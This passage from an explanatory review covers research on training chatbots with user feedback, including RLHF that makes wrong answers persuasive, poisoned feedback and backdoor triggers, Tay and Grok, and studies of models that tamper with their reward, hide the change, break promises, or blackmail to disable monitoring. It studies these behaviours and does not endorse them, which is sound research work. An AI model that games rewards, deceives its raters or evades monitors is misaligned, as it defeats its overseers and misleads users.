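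In a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examine how misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences. They cite evidence that models can reproduce aspects of human thinking, which gives some support to simulating users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether those tactics change what people believe and do. It did not train models on the participants' feedback, but the distinction matters here because Williams and colleagues could measure effects on beliefs and actions only in simulated users.

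### Real people and convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder form of deception on real people. The researchers examined whether ordinary training on human judgments makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone or design the rewards to encourage it.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. These votes are a form of user feedback, since the voters ask their own questions. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded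 it for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
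| Reading, votes by Chatbot Arena users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the judges had not become careless. The reading model got better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong choice. The programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the judges' own tests.

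Some of this may simply be better writing. The original reading model sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easier to spot, so any training that made it more coherent would have made them less obvious. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the choice of reward mattered, not just the extra training.

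The judges were paid, and the model had been trained on other people's votes. Williams and colleagues argue that training on users would make the problem worse, because a chatbot has no information about the annotator who will grade it but may have a lot about the user it is talking to. Their argument is convincing for therapy and personal advice. In programming, training on users could reduce the problem, since a user who runs the code for a week can find faults that a student with ten minutes would miss.

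### When the chatbot can change what users want

The simulated users had fixed tastes, and the chatbot learned to exploit them. A chatbot could also earn more approval by changing people's tastes, the possibility that Krueger and colleagues studied in news recommendation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this mathematically. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind θ, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions, and which the system's actions can alter. A system that collects approval as it goes along then maximises

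total reward = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₜ), summed over *H* steps,

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what the system does, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that moment.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that always shows them earns

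−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

Converting Bob yields a higher total reward when the interaction lasts three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than before it, influencing them is the best policy over a long enough period. This holds however unpleasant the change is, because the person goes through it only once and the higher reward continues at every step afterwards.

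Rewarding only immediate reactions also has risks, because some harmful influence raises the reward only in the short term. Clickbait gets a click today but later loses the reader's trust, so rewarding a system over a longer period discourages it. Similarly, the couple's anger at the restaurant would count against the false booking if the reward covered that evening. A longer period would therefore discourage the lie about the table but could encourage the conversion of Bob. OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction involves the same trade-off.

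Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which version of a person the system should satisfy and find a flaw in each. These five show the range.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing them can pay, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person at the start | The system holds them to views they might have outgrown |
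| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer the result to no system | Often the only policy allowed is to do nothing |

They consider standard RLHF closest to the second row, because people judge a reply after it has influenced them. The same is true when users give a thumbs-up. If a chatbot persuades someone over several messages that their family is against them, that person already believes it when they rate the chatbot.

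Not all influence is bad. People use tutors and therapists partly to change, and a student who has come to enjoy algebra may be glad of the change even if they would have refused it at the start. Bob, as a believer, would also say he was glad. Carroll and colleagues show that the two cases can have the same mathematical form, so no formula applied to the ratings alone can separate them. Someone has to judge whether the way the person changed was acceptable, and the person's approval afterwards isn't enough to decide that.

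## Can users' feedback make a chatbot hateful or dangerous?

In the experiments on manipulation, the chatbot usually misled the same person who rated it. A chatbot can also insult people who never use it, help someone to hurt them, or repeat a lie that a hostile user has planted. Users' behaviour could make a chatbot more likely to do these things in five ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

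| Route | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot learns to write as its users do | Moderate: imitating users made one chatbot worse, but the test did not measure hatefulness |
| Some users reward hateful or dangerous replies | Weak: such users exist, but their effect on deployed chatbots is unclear |
| Users punish refusals | Strong for the bias in the reward, weaker for the harm that results |
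| Hostile users poison the feedback | Strong for small open models, uncertain for commercial chatbots |
| The people harmed are outside the conversation and have no vote | Certain, because of how feedback works, but the size of the effect is hard to measure |

### Tay and Grok

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

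Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames Tay's offensive messages on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, which the company did not specify. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked this kind of attack. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". It describes Tay as first parroting people and later producing offensive messages of its own. Tay's website had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

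Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have repeated words on request, stored users' phrases and reused them, or changed its weights after conversations. Microsoft never fully published how Tay worked, and nothing it did publish describes a reward based on users' reactions. Tay therefore provides very little evidence about training on users' approval, though it is good evidence that hostile users can find a public chatbot within hours.

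Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, looks like a similar case. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said the update, which contained outdated code and was active for 16 hours, was independent of the language model itself.

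xAI also blamed Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said this led Grok to give unethical or controversial opinions "to engage the user", as quoted in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

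This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check the code. But it is plausible, because new instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour within hours without any training. If it is right, users' posts affected Grok as input for its replies, and nobody's votes were involved. That would make the problem quicker to fix, because a company can delete an instruction at once, whereas behaviour learned in training remains until the company retrains the model or goes back to an older one.

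### What BlenderBot's users wrote, liked and flagged

Meta has published much better data on a chatbot that did learn from its users. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked every reply before it appeared and replaced suspicious ones with a change of subject.

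In the first results, users marked only about 15 of 9,197 messages (0.16%) from the largest version as rude or inappropriate, and about six of 15,088 (0.04%) from a much smaller one. Shuster and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions because they collected the data at different times.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed 227,637 conversations and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 conversations met that definition. They also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of about 13,000 messages.

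| Share of messages | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Chatbot's messages that users marked inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Chatbot's messages that users liked | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Crowdworkers found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial conversations as in the others, but the users in them flagged no more replies as inappropriate than other users did. People who provoke a chatbot evidently seldom report the inappropriate replies they get. Some may not have bothered, since they gave less feedback of most kinds. Crowdworkers also disagreed with many of the users' flags, and considered 46% of the flagged replies good. Even so, a developer who relied on users' flags would have thought the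 chatbot behaved equally well in both kinds of conversation.

The table also shows why it is risky to train a chatbot to imitate its users, whose messages were inappropriate far more often than the chatbot's. When Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version on what users had written, the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. This drop doesn't prove that the chatbot became more hateful, because the score covers relevance and sense as well as manners, and people may write differently from the way they want a chatbot to write.

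Users' votes were a poor guide to safety. A reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones 79.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one trained on crowdworkers' ratings. Adding users' votes to the crowdworkers' ratings, after filtering out suspicious users, raised overall accuracy slightly, from 88.8% to 89.2%, but lowered safety accuracy to 87.6%. Adding datasets built for safety raised safety accuracy to 98.2%, though the safety test came from one of those datasets.

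Xu and colleagues then used their best reward model, which had learned from users' votes, crowdworkers' ratings and the safety data, to label the chatbot's old replies as good or bad. Training the small version on these labels improved it overall, and the share of its replies rated good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%. But it did not become safer, and in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suggest that safety was only one of many things the reward measured, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe.

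They got much better results by teaching the chatbot what to say instead. They trained it on replies that named the sensitive topic and suggested talking about something else, and on counterexamples that discouraged such replies in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, and the overall score stayed at 90.4%. However, the same classifier picked out the unsafe training examples and scored the test, so any kind of abuse it couldn't detect would have been missed in both.

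Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the full-sized BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. These figures show that learning from a public with many hostile members need not ruin a chatbot, although they come from conversations that were safe to begin with and so don't show how it coped with abuse. Xu and colleagues had filtered the data carefully and discarded positive examples from users who wrote unsafe messages.

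The number of hostile users also depends on publicity. Before the launch, Meta used advertisements to recruit a small group of BlenderBot users, and far fewer of them were hostile. After BlenderBot drew attention in the press and on social media, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. A filter that works well during a quiet trial may therefore have to handle messages from very different users a week after launch.

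### Did votes make Replika harass people?

Users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, have complained that the chatbot sexually harassed them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews in Google's app store and analysed 800 that described such harassment. In 22% of these cases the chatbot persistently ignored limits that the user had set, and in 13% it made an unwanted request to exchange photos. The complaints go back to 2017, according to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*. Reviews can't show how common the harassment was, because most users never write one.

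Votes could have contributed, since Replika says that it uses upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its language model. If people who want a romance upvote flirtation, a model that serves everyone may learn to flirt with people who wanted a friend. But the reviews aren't a test of this explanation, and some reviewers found that voting made no difference. One reviewer, quoted by the news site Sify, complained that Replika kept pursuing a romance no matter how many downvotes it got.

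That complaint has several possible explanations. Other users' upvotes may have outweighed the downvotes, the company may have retrained the model too seldom for the reviewer to notice, or votes may have had little influence at all. Other causes had nothing to do with training. According to The Decoder, the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had considered limiting romantic conversations but kept them because users reported that the conversations eased loneliness. Users also accused the company of luring them in with advertisements that promised sexual content. A chatbot from a company that sells romance will probably make advances whether or not it is trained on votes.

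### What a separate safety reward can and can't do

There is stronger evidence that users punish refusals. At Meta, the model that predicted hearts gave low scores even to justified refusals, and Peng and colleagues found that a few hundred complaints about refusals could spoil a reward model. These users need not be malicious. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stronger dose of a painkiller may be in real pain and annoyed to be sent to a doctor.

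A separate safety reward can outweigh users' annoyance at refusals. In an example with invented numbers, predicted approval is 0.8 for naming the dose and 0.1 for refusing, and approval has a weight of 0.3 in the total reward. Naming the dose then earns 0.21 more than refusing. Adding a safety score, also with a weight of 0.3, that is 1 for refusing and 0 for naming the dose puts refusing ahead by 0.09. If the chatbot starts by refusing 90% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, training raises refusals to 96%.

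If the safety model doesn't detect the danger, it gives both replies the same score, so the lead of 0.21 remains and the same training cuts refusals from 90% to 52%. A larger weight on safety wouldn't help, because it would be multiplying a difference of zero.

The harms a safety model recognises depend on its training data. Han and colleagues trained theirs on experts' comparisons of replies to selected prompts with harmful intent. Such a model should recognise an open request for a weapon, but it is less likely to notice harm in an answer to an innocent question, such as a false rumour about a bank or code that leaves customers' data exposed.

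Xu and colleagues tested BlenderBot's safety classifier on four public test sets and on messages from the real deployment. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was between 80 and 94 out of 100 on the public test sets but only 51 on the deployment messages. The comparison somewhat understates the classifier's performance in deployment, because it had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, so the ones that reached users were those it had missed.

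Retraining on annotated messages from the deployment raised the score to 98. Scores on three of the public test sets hardly changed, but the score on the fourth, which consists of deliberately difficult messages, fell from 86 to 79. Developers also can't retrain this way until someone has found the missed messages. If users are pleased with the harmful replies they receive, as some of BlenderBot's hostile users seem to have been, their votes won't help the developer find those messages.

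### Telling helpers from trolls

Developers could try to ignore users who vote in bad faith. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of doing this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. "Helpers" labelled them correctly, while "trolls" mislabelled them in various ways. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

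Their filters look for labels that are improbable given other people's data. The program divides the labels into several parts and trains a model on all but one. It then compares the model's predictions with the labels in the part left out, and repeats this for each part. A developer can remove each label that differs from the prediction, remove every user whose labels differ too often, or do both. The table gives the classifier's error rate when half of the users were trolls and when none were.

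| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of all false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining both filters worked best against trolls who reverse their labels, because people who give one false label tend to give others. Removing users alone discarded too many correct labels, since a fifth of these trolls' labels were still right.

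Another method avoids the choice between keeping and removing a whole user. It scores each label by

trust = α · *f* + (1 − α) · (average *f* of the same user's other labels),

where *f* is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and α sets how much that label counts compared with the user's record. Suppose that two people mark the same insult as safe, the model gives this a probability of 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first person's other labels average 0.9, the label gets a trust score of 0.75. If the second person's average 0.2, it gets 0.4, and the developer can discard it while keeping the other. This method reduced the error rate from 31% to 15%.

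None of the filters helped against trolls who wrote subtly abusive messages and always marked them as safe, and most made things worse. Ju and colleagues think one reason may be that the data contained no correct labels for messages of this kind, so the model had no basis for labeling them differently. This attack is also realistic, because a group that wants a chatbot to use a coded insult will upvote the insult, and hardly anyone else will have voted on it.

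The experiment was deliberately harsh, with very little data and as many trolls as helpers. The researchers also tried the approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages again made the bad ones easier to find. However, detecting poor or abusive messages is easier than detecting dishonest votes on a chatbot's replies.

### Poisoned ratings

*Feedback poisoning* is giving feedback to push the trained model towards bad behaviour that the attacker has chosen. A careful attacker leaves most of the chatbot's behaviour unchanged to avoid detection. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator and wants to plant a secret word that turns off the chatbot's refusals. The attacker puts the word in harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as better.

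They simulated this by altering part of a public dataset of human preferences. Falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer reply from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Without the word, the model was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Corrupting the chatbot itself was much harder. With models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attack worked only when about 5% of the comparisons were false, or 3% if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr point out that an attacker can mislabel the replies used to train the reward model, but cannot control what the chatbot writes in the later reinforcement learning. The attack can influence the chatbot only through the reward model, and a weak effect on the reward model does not carry over.

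Rando and Tramèr think it may be impractical for an attacker to make 5% of the ratings false, which would take 50,000 false ratings in a set of a million. They also assumed that nobody checks the annotators' work and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training. But they warn that the problem could get worse if companies automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

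### Can one user change the chatbot for everyone?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by a user who can only write messages and vote on the replies. The attacker phrases requests so that the chatbot gives a false answer some of the time, and upvotes that answer when it appears. If the developer trains the chatbot on those votes, it can become more likely to give the false answer even when other people ask an ordinary question.

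In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. Most of the training used KTO, which trains a model directly on single votes. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false answer, or between secure and insecure code. They also asked it open questions without suggesting answers.

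| What the attacker wanted | Chose it from two options | Produced it when asked openly |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, the "wag" | 65%, up from 5% | Almost never |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Almost never |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the figures for the wag and the code mean that the model chose the false answer about half the time or slightly more. The result for financial news is stronger. But for both kinds of false fact, the model returned to its earlier answers when it had to reply in its own words, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false answer appeared in 16% of replies. An ordinary user would not cast that many votes, and a sensible developer would notice that half of the data looked alike.

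The insecure code is the most worrying result, since the model wrote it unprompted in most of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. Models are trained on plenty of insecure code, so the attacker only had to make it the usual output. Because the code runs, a programmer may well give it a thumbs-up.

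The attack also worked with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that the share mattered more. Both results may be right, because the attacks are different. Honest feedback about recipes and holiday plans doesn't contradict a false claim about the stock market, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the attack. An attack on refusals, however, has to overcome all the honest examples that teach the model to refuse.

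The effect also depends on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO instead of KTO for the invented animal, the effect was about 11% with two options and 5% with open questions. This is far smaller than the 65% they got with KTO, though they call the results comparable. Training a reward model first and then applying it to ordinary requests may protect the chatbot further, because it has to produce the false answer by itself before the reward model can reinforce it.

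The experiments used small models without the safeguards of a commercial service, and the researchers simulated the attacker's votes. The models' scores on general test questions changed little, so a developer who looked only at such scores would miss the attack. The experiments make it plausible that one persistent person could bias a narrow part of a chatbot's behaviour, but they don't show that one person could make it hateful in general.

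A simple defence is to limit how much any account can contribute. If developers count only five votes per account, an attacker needs 20 accounts to cast 100. That stops a lone user but not an organised group. Developers can also discard votes on replies whose wording the user dictated, because those votes provide little information about what the chatbot would have written by itself. This would prevent the simplest versions of the attack, though a patient attacker could wait for the chatbot to make the desired mistake on its own.

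Other checks have to look at the content. A program can scan code for known security flaws, and a person or a model with access to reliable news can check a claim about share prices. These checks don't depend on other users having voted on the same subject, so they work where Ju and colleagues' filters are weakest. But as with a safety classifier, someone has to think of the danger in advance.

### People without a vote

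Even if every user votes honestly, a reply may harm people outside the conversation. A user who asks for a cruel joke about a colleague's accent may love the result, but the colleague never gets to vote on it. Neither do customers whose data leaks through insecure code or investors who lose money because of a false story.

As with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, collecting more votes doesn't help, because none of them come from the people harmed.

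BlenderBot's data gives a rough idea of how often users and outsiders disagree. Crowdworkers rated 91.7% of the replies that users liked as good in ordinary conversations, but only 80.9% in adversarial ones. These figures do not measure harm to third parties, because many of the remaining replies were probably dull or confused rather than offensive. They do show that approval from hostile users is a less reliable sign of what a stranger would accept.

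Crowdworkers can partly represent outsiders, because they have nothing to gain from the reply. They are less useful when an insult uses coded language they don't know, or when the harm depends on facts about a particular person. A developer can ask members of the most frequently attacked groups to help write the guidelines and judge the replies, but it has to decide whom to ask.

Tay and Grok insulted people in public, which is unusual for chatbots. Anyone could see the posts, including people who had never spoken to either chatbot, and the companies acted within a day or so. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI's first response credited the millions of users on X with helping it find faults quickly. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so if a chatbot gives the same hateful answer to a thousand people who enjoy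 it, the developer may receive many thumbs-ups and no complaints.

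## Has the chatbot learned to help, or to win approval?

Even if many users like a hateful answer, their ratings don't show why the chatbot gave it. It may have a general aim of pleasing whoever it talks to, or it may have habits, such as agreeing, praising and reassuring, that earned good ratings in the past. Here, a chatbot counts as having the aim if changing its prediction of the user's reaction changes its replies. A chatbot with only the habits responds to familiar features of a conversation, whether or not the user will like the reply.

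The two kinds of chatbot would behave differently in new situations. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a memory and lets it write to users unprompted. A chatbot that aims to please might work out when each user is loneliest and write then, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A chatbot that had only learned habits would probably just fill its messages with the usual praise.

### Four tests

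In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot's booking tool fails. The user needs to know this, even if they would rather not hear it. A developer could try four tests on a chatbot in this situation.

| Test | If it has learned to help | If it aims at approval | If it has habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change whether the user can see the failure | Reports it either way | Reports it only if the user can see it | Gives its usual answer either way |
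| Change the cues about who the user is | Adjusts its tone but not the facts | Tells each user what they want to hear | Reacts to familiar cues, even where flattery won't please |
| Move it to a new task where approval and benefit separate | Does what benefits the user | Finds a new way to win approval | Repeats what worked before |
| Examine its reasoning or internal activity | The user's needs drive the reply | A prediction of approval drives the reply | Praise, agreement and reassurance have separate triggers |

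No single test is conclusive. For example, a chatbot might have learned to report errors whenever a message mentions an automatic alert. In the first test, this more specific habit would look like an aim.

The experiments closest to these tests used automated graders, paid judges, votes from a public website, or finished models whose training is partly secret. None trained a chatbot on its own users' reactions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results, and a model's written reasoning may not show its real reasons.

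### Changing what the rater sees or rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* identifies two faults to look for in the first test. If raters see only part of what happened, a policy that gets the best possible ratings but not the highest true reward must have at least one of them. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy raises its ratings by making people overestimate its work. In *overjustification*, it does too much to make its good work visible, which leaves the person it works for worse off. For example, a booking assistant might hide a failed booking or send five confirmations of a successful one.

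The experiment by Wen and colleagues had part of this design. Evaluators without a time limit had already determined the right answer to each reading question, so the hurried judges' decisions didn't affect which answers counted as correct. Those judges accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but that doesn't show that the model took their limits into account. In a fuller test, researchers would tell the same trained model that its judge has either three minutes or a whole afternoon, and check whether its arguments change.

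Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, *f*, and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

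gap = R(grader wants *f*, users don't) − R(users want *f*, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of programs written in style *f*. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap and one that follows users has a negative gap. A model with a fixed habit has a gap near zero.

The documents had to describe conflicting preferences, because when the researchers described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. A change in style then didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

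Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, while the balance between following users and following OpenAI's leaders changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In these documents, the preferences of the grader and OpenAI's leaders were always opposed.

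| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was therefore very honest when it predicted that honesty would score well, but seldom honest otherwise. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like an aim to please the scorer, at least in one training run and on fairly short tasks.

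It is less clear whether the method would detect an aim of pleasing *users*. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders respectively. The method identified the aims of the grader and leader versions on all four sets of tasks. But on three of the four, the version trained to please users followed the grader slightly more than users. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing tendency to follow the grader.

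A chatbot trained on hearts would also need a different contrast, because its users also grade its answers. The documents would have to describe users who give hearts to reassuring answers but are better off with frank ones.

### Changing who the user seems to be

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement. They counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points.

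An earlier conversation with the user also increased unwarranted agreement, but so did a conversation with somebody else. A long, impersonal text lowered it slightly. If the models had been inferring what would please this particular user, a stranger's conversation should have had little effect. This suggests that part of the increase comes from a general tendency to agree more in personal conversations.

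Evidence on political opinions gives more support to the idea of tailoring. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models shifted towards a user's political perspective only when they could accurately infer the user's views from earlier conversations. The user's demographic group made no significant difference. However, a model may mirror a user's politics because people in its training text tend to talk to like-minded people, not because it has learned to win approval.

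The wording of a request matters too. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, presented the same situations to nine open models in eight ways. The models often sided with users more when the users asked for reassurance or described distress, and less when they asked for an independent judgment. The second result is consistent with both an aim and a habit, because those users had asked for frankness.

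Even very selective flattery doesn't require a chatbot to have an aim. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose favourite colour was red. Liking red has nothing to do with wanting encouragement, so the chatbot could have learned this as a simple rule without predicting anyone's reaction.

### Moving the model to a new setting

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* whether flattery could lead to worse behaviour. They trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, which it could earn first by agreeing with users' political views and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It altered the reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change.

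The experiment shows that such a progression is possible, but it was rare even under favourable conditions. Wen and colleagues point out that the rewards were designed to be easy to game and guided the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. Because the training also included the checklist stage, the tampering cannot be attributed to flattery alone.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a model with a general aim. The researchers trained a model on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these biases. The model also exploited other biases that appeared only in the documents. Rewarded habits can't easily explain this, because the model had never been rewarded for exploiting those biases.

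The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and read the replies, which is all that most people outside an AI company can do.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of exercise with 56 models and an AI investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, and most had learned not to admit it. The investigator could make ten guesses after each investigation.

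Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in everyday replies. The investigator found a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 investigations through conversation alone, but in 41 when it could also read summaries of conversations run by an automated tester. Successful investigations identified a behaviour but not the reason for it, and a chatbot can defer to users from habit rather than to win approval.

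Learning to cheat in one setting can also lead a model to misbehave in others. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), trained models on programming tasks whose tests they could cheat. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals.

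*Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions describe the cheating as acceptable, prevented this most reliably. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not develop. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats without permission also learns to act like the kind of character who breaks rules, while one with permission learns only to cheat.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. This willingness did not increase in training runs where it never learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, its misbehaviour stayed close to the level of models that had never cheated.

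They then tried to give a model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view, even in a debate, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. A chatbot's stated opinion of flattery may therefore not reliably predict what it will learn from being rewarded for flattery.

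Inoculation may also be less dependable than these results suggest. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only in contexts with particular triggers.

There is some reason to expect misbehaviour learned from user feedback to spread in a similar way. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage risky actions also began to lie about bookings. But flattery is often just exaggerated politeness, so it is a less clear violation than cheating on a test. If wider misbehaviour comes from learning to be a rule-breaker, mild flattery should cause less of it than lying to users does.

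### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity at each word is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over replies that show some behaviour, then subtract the average over replies that don't. The result is a *direction* for that behaviour. Adding it to the model's activity while the model writes should make the behaviour more common.

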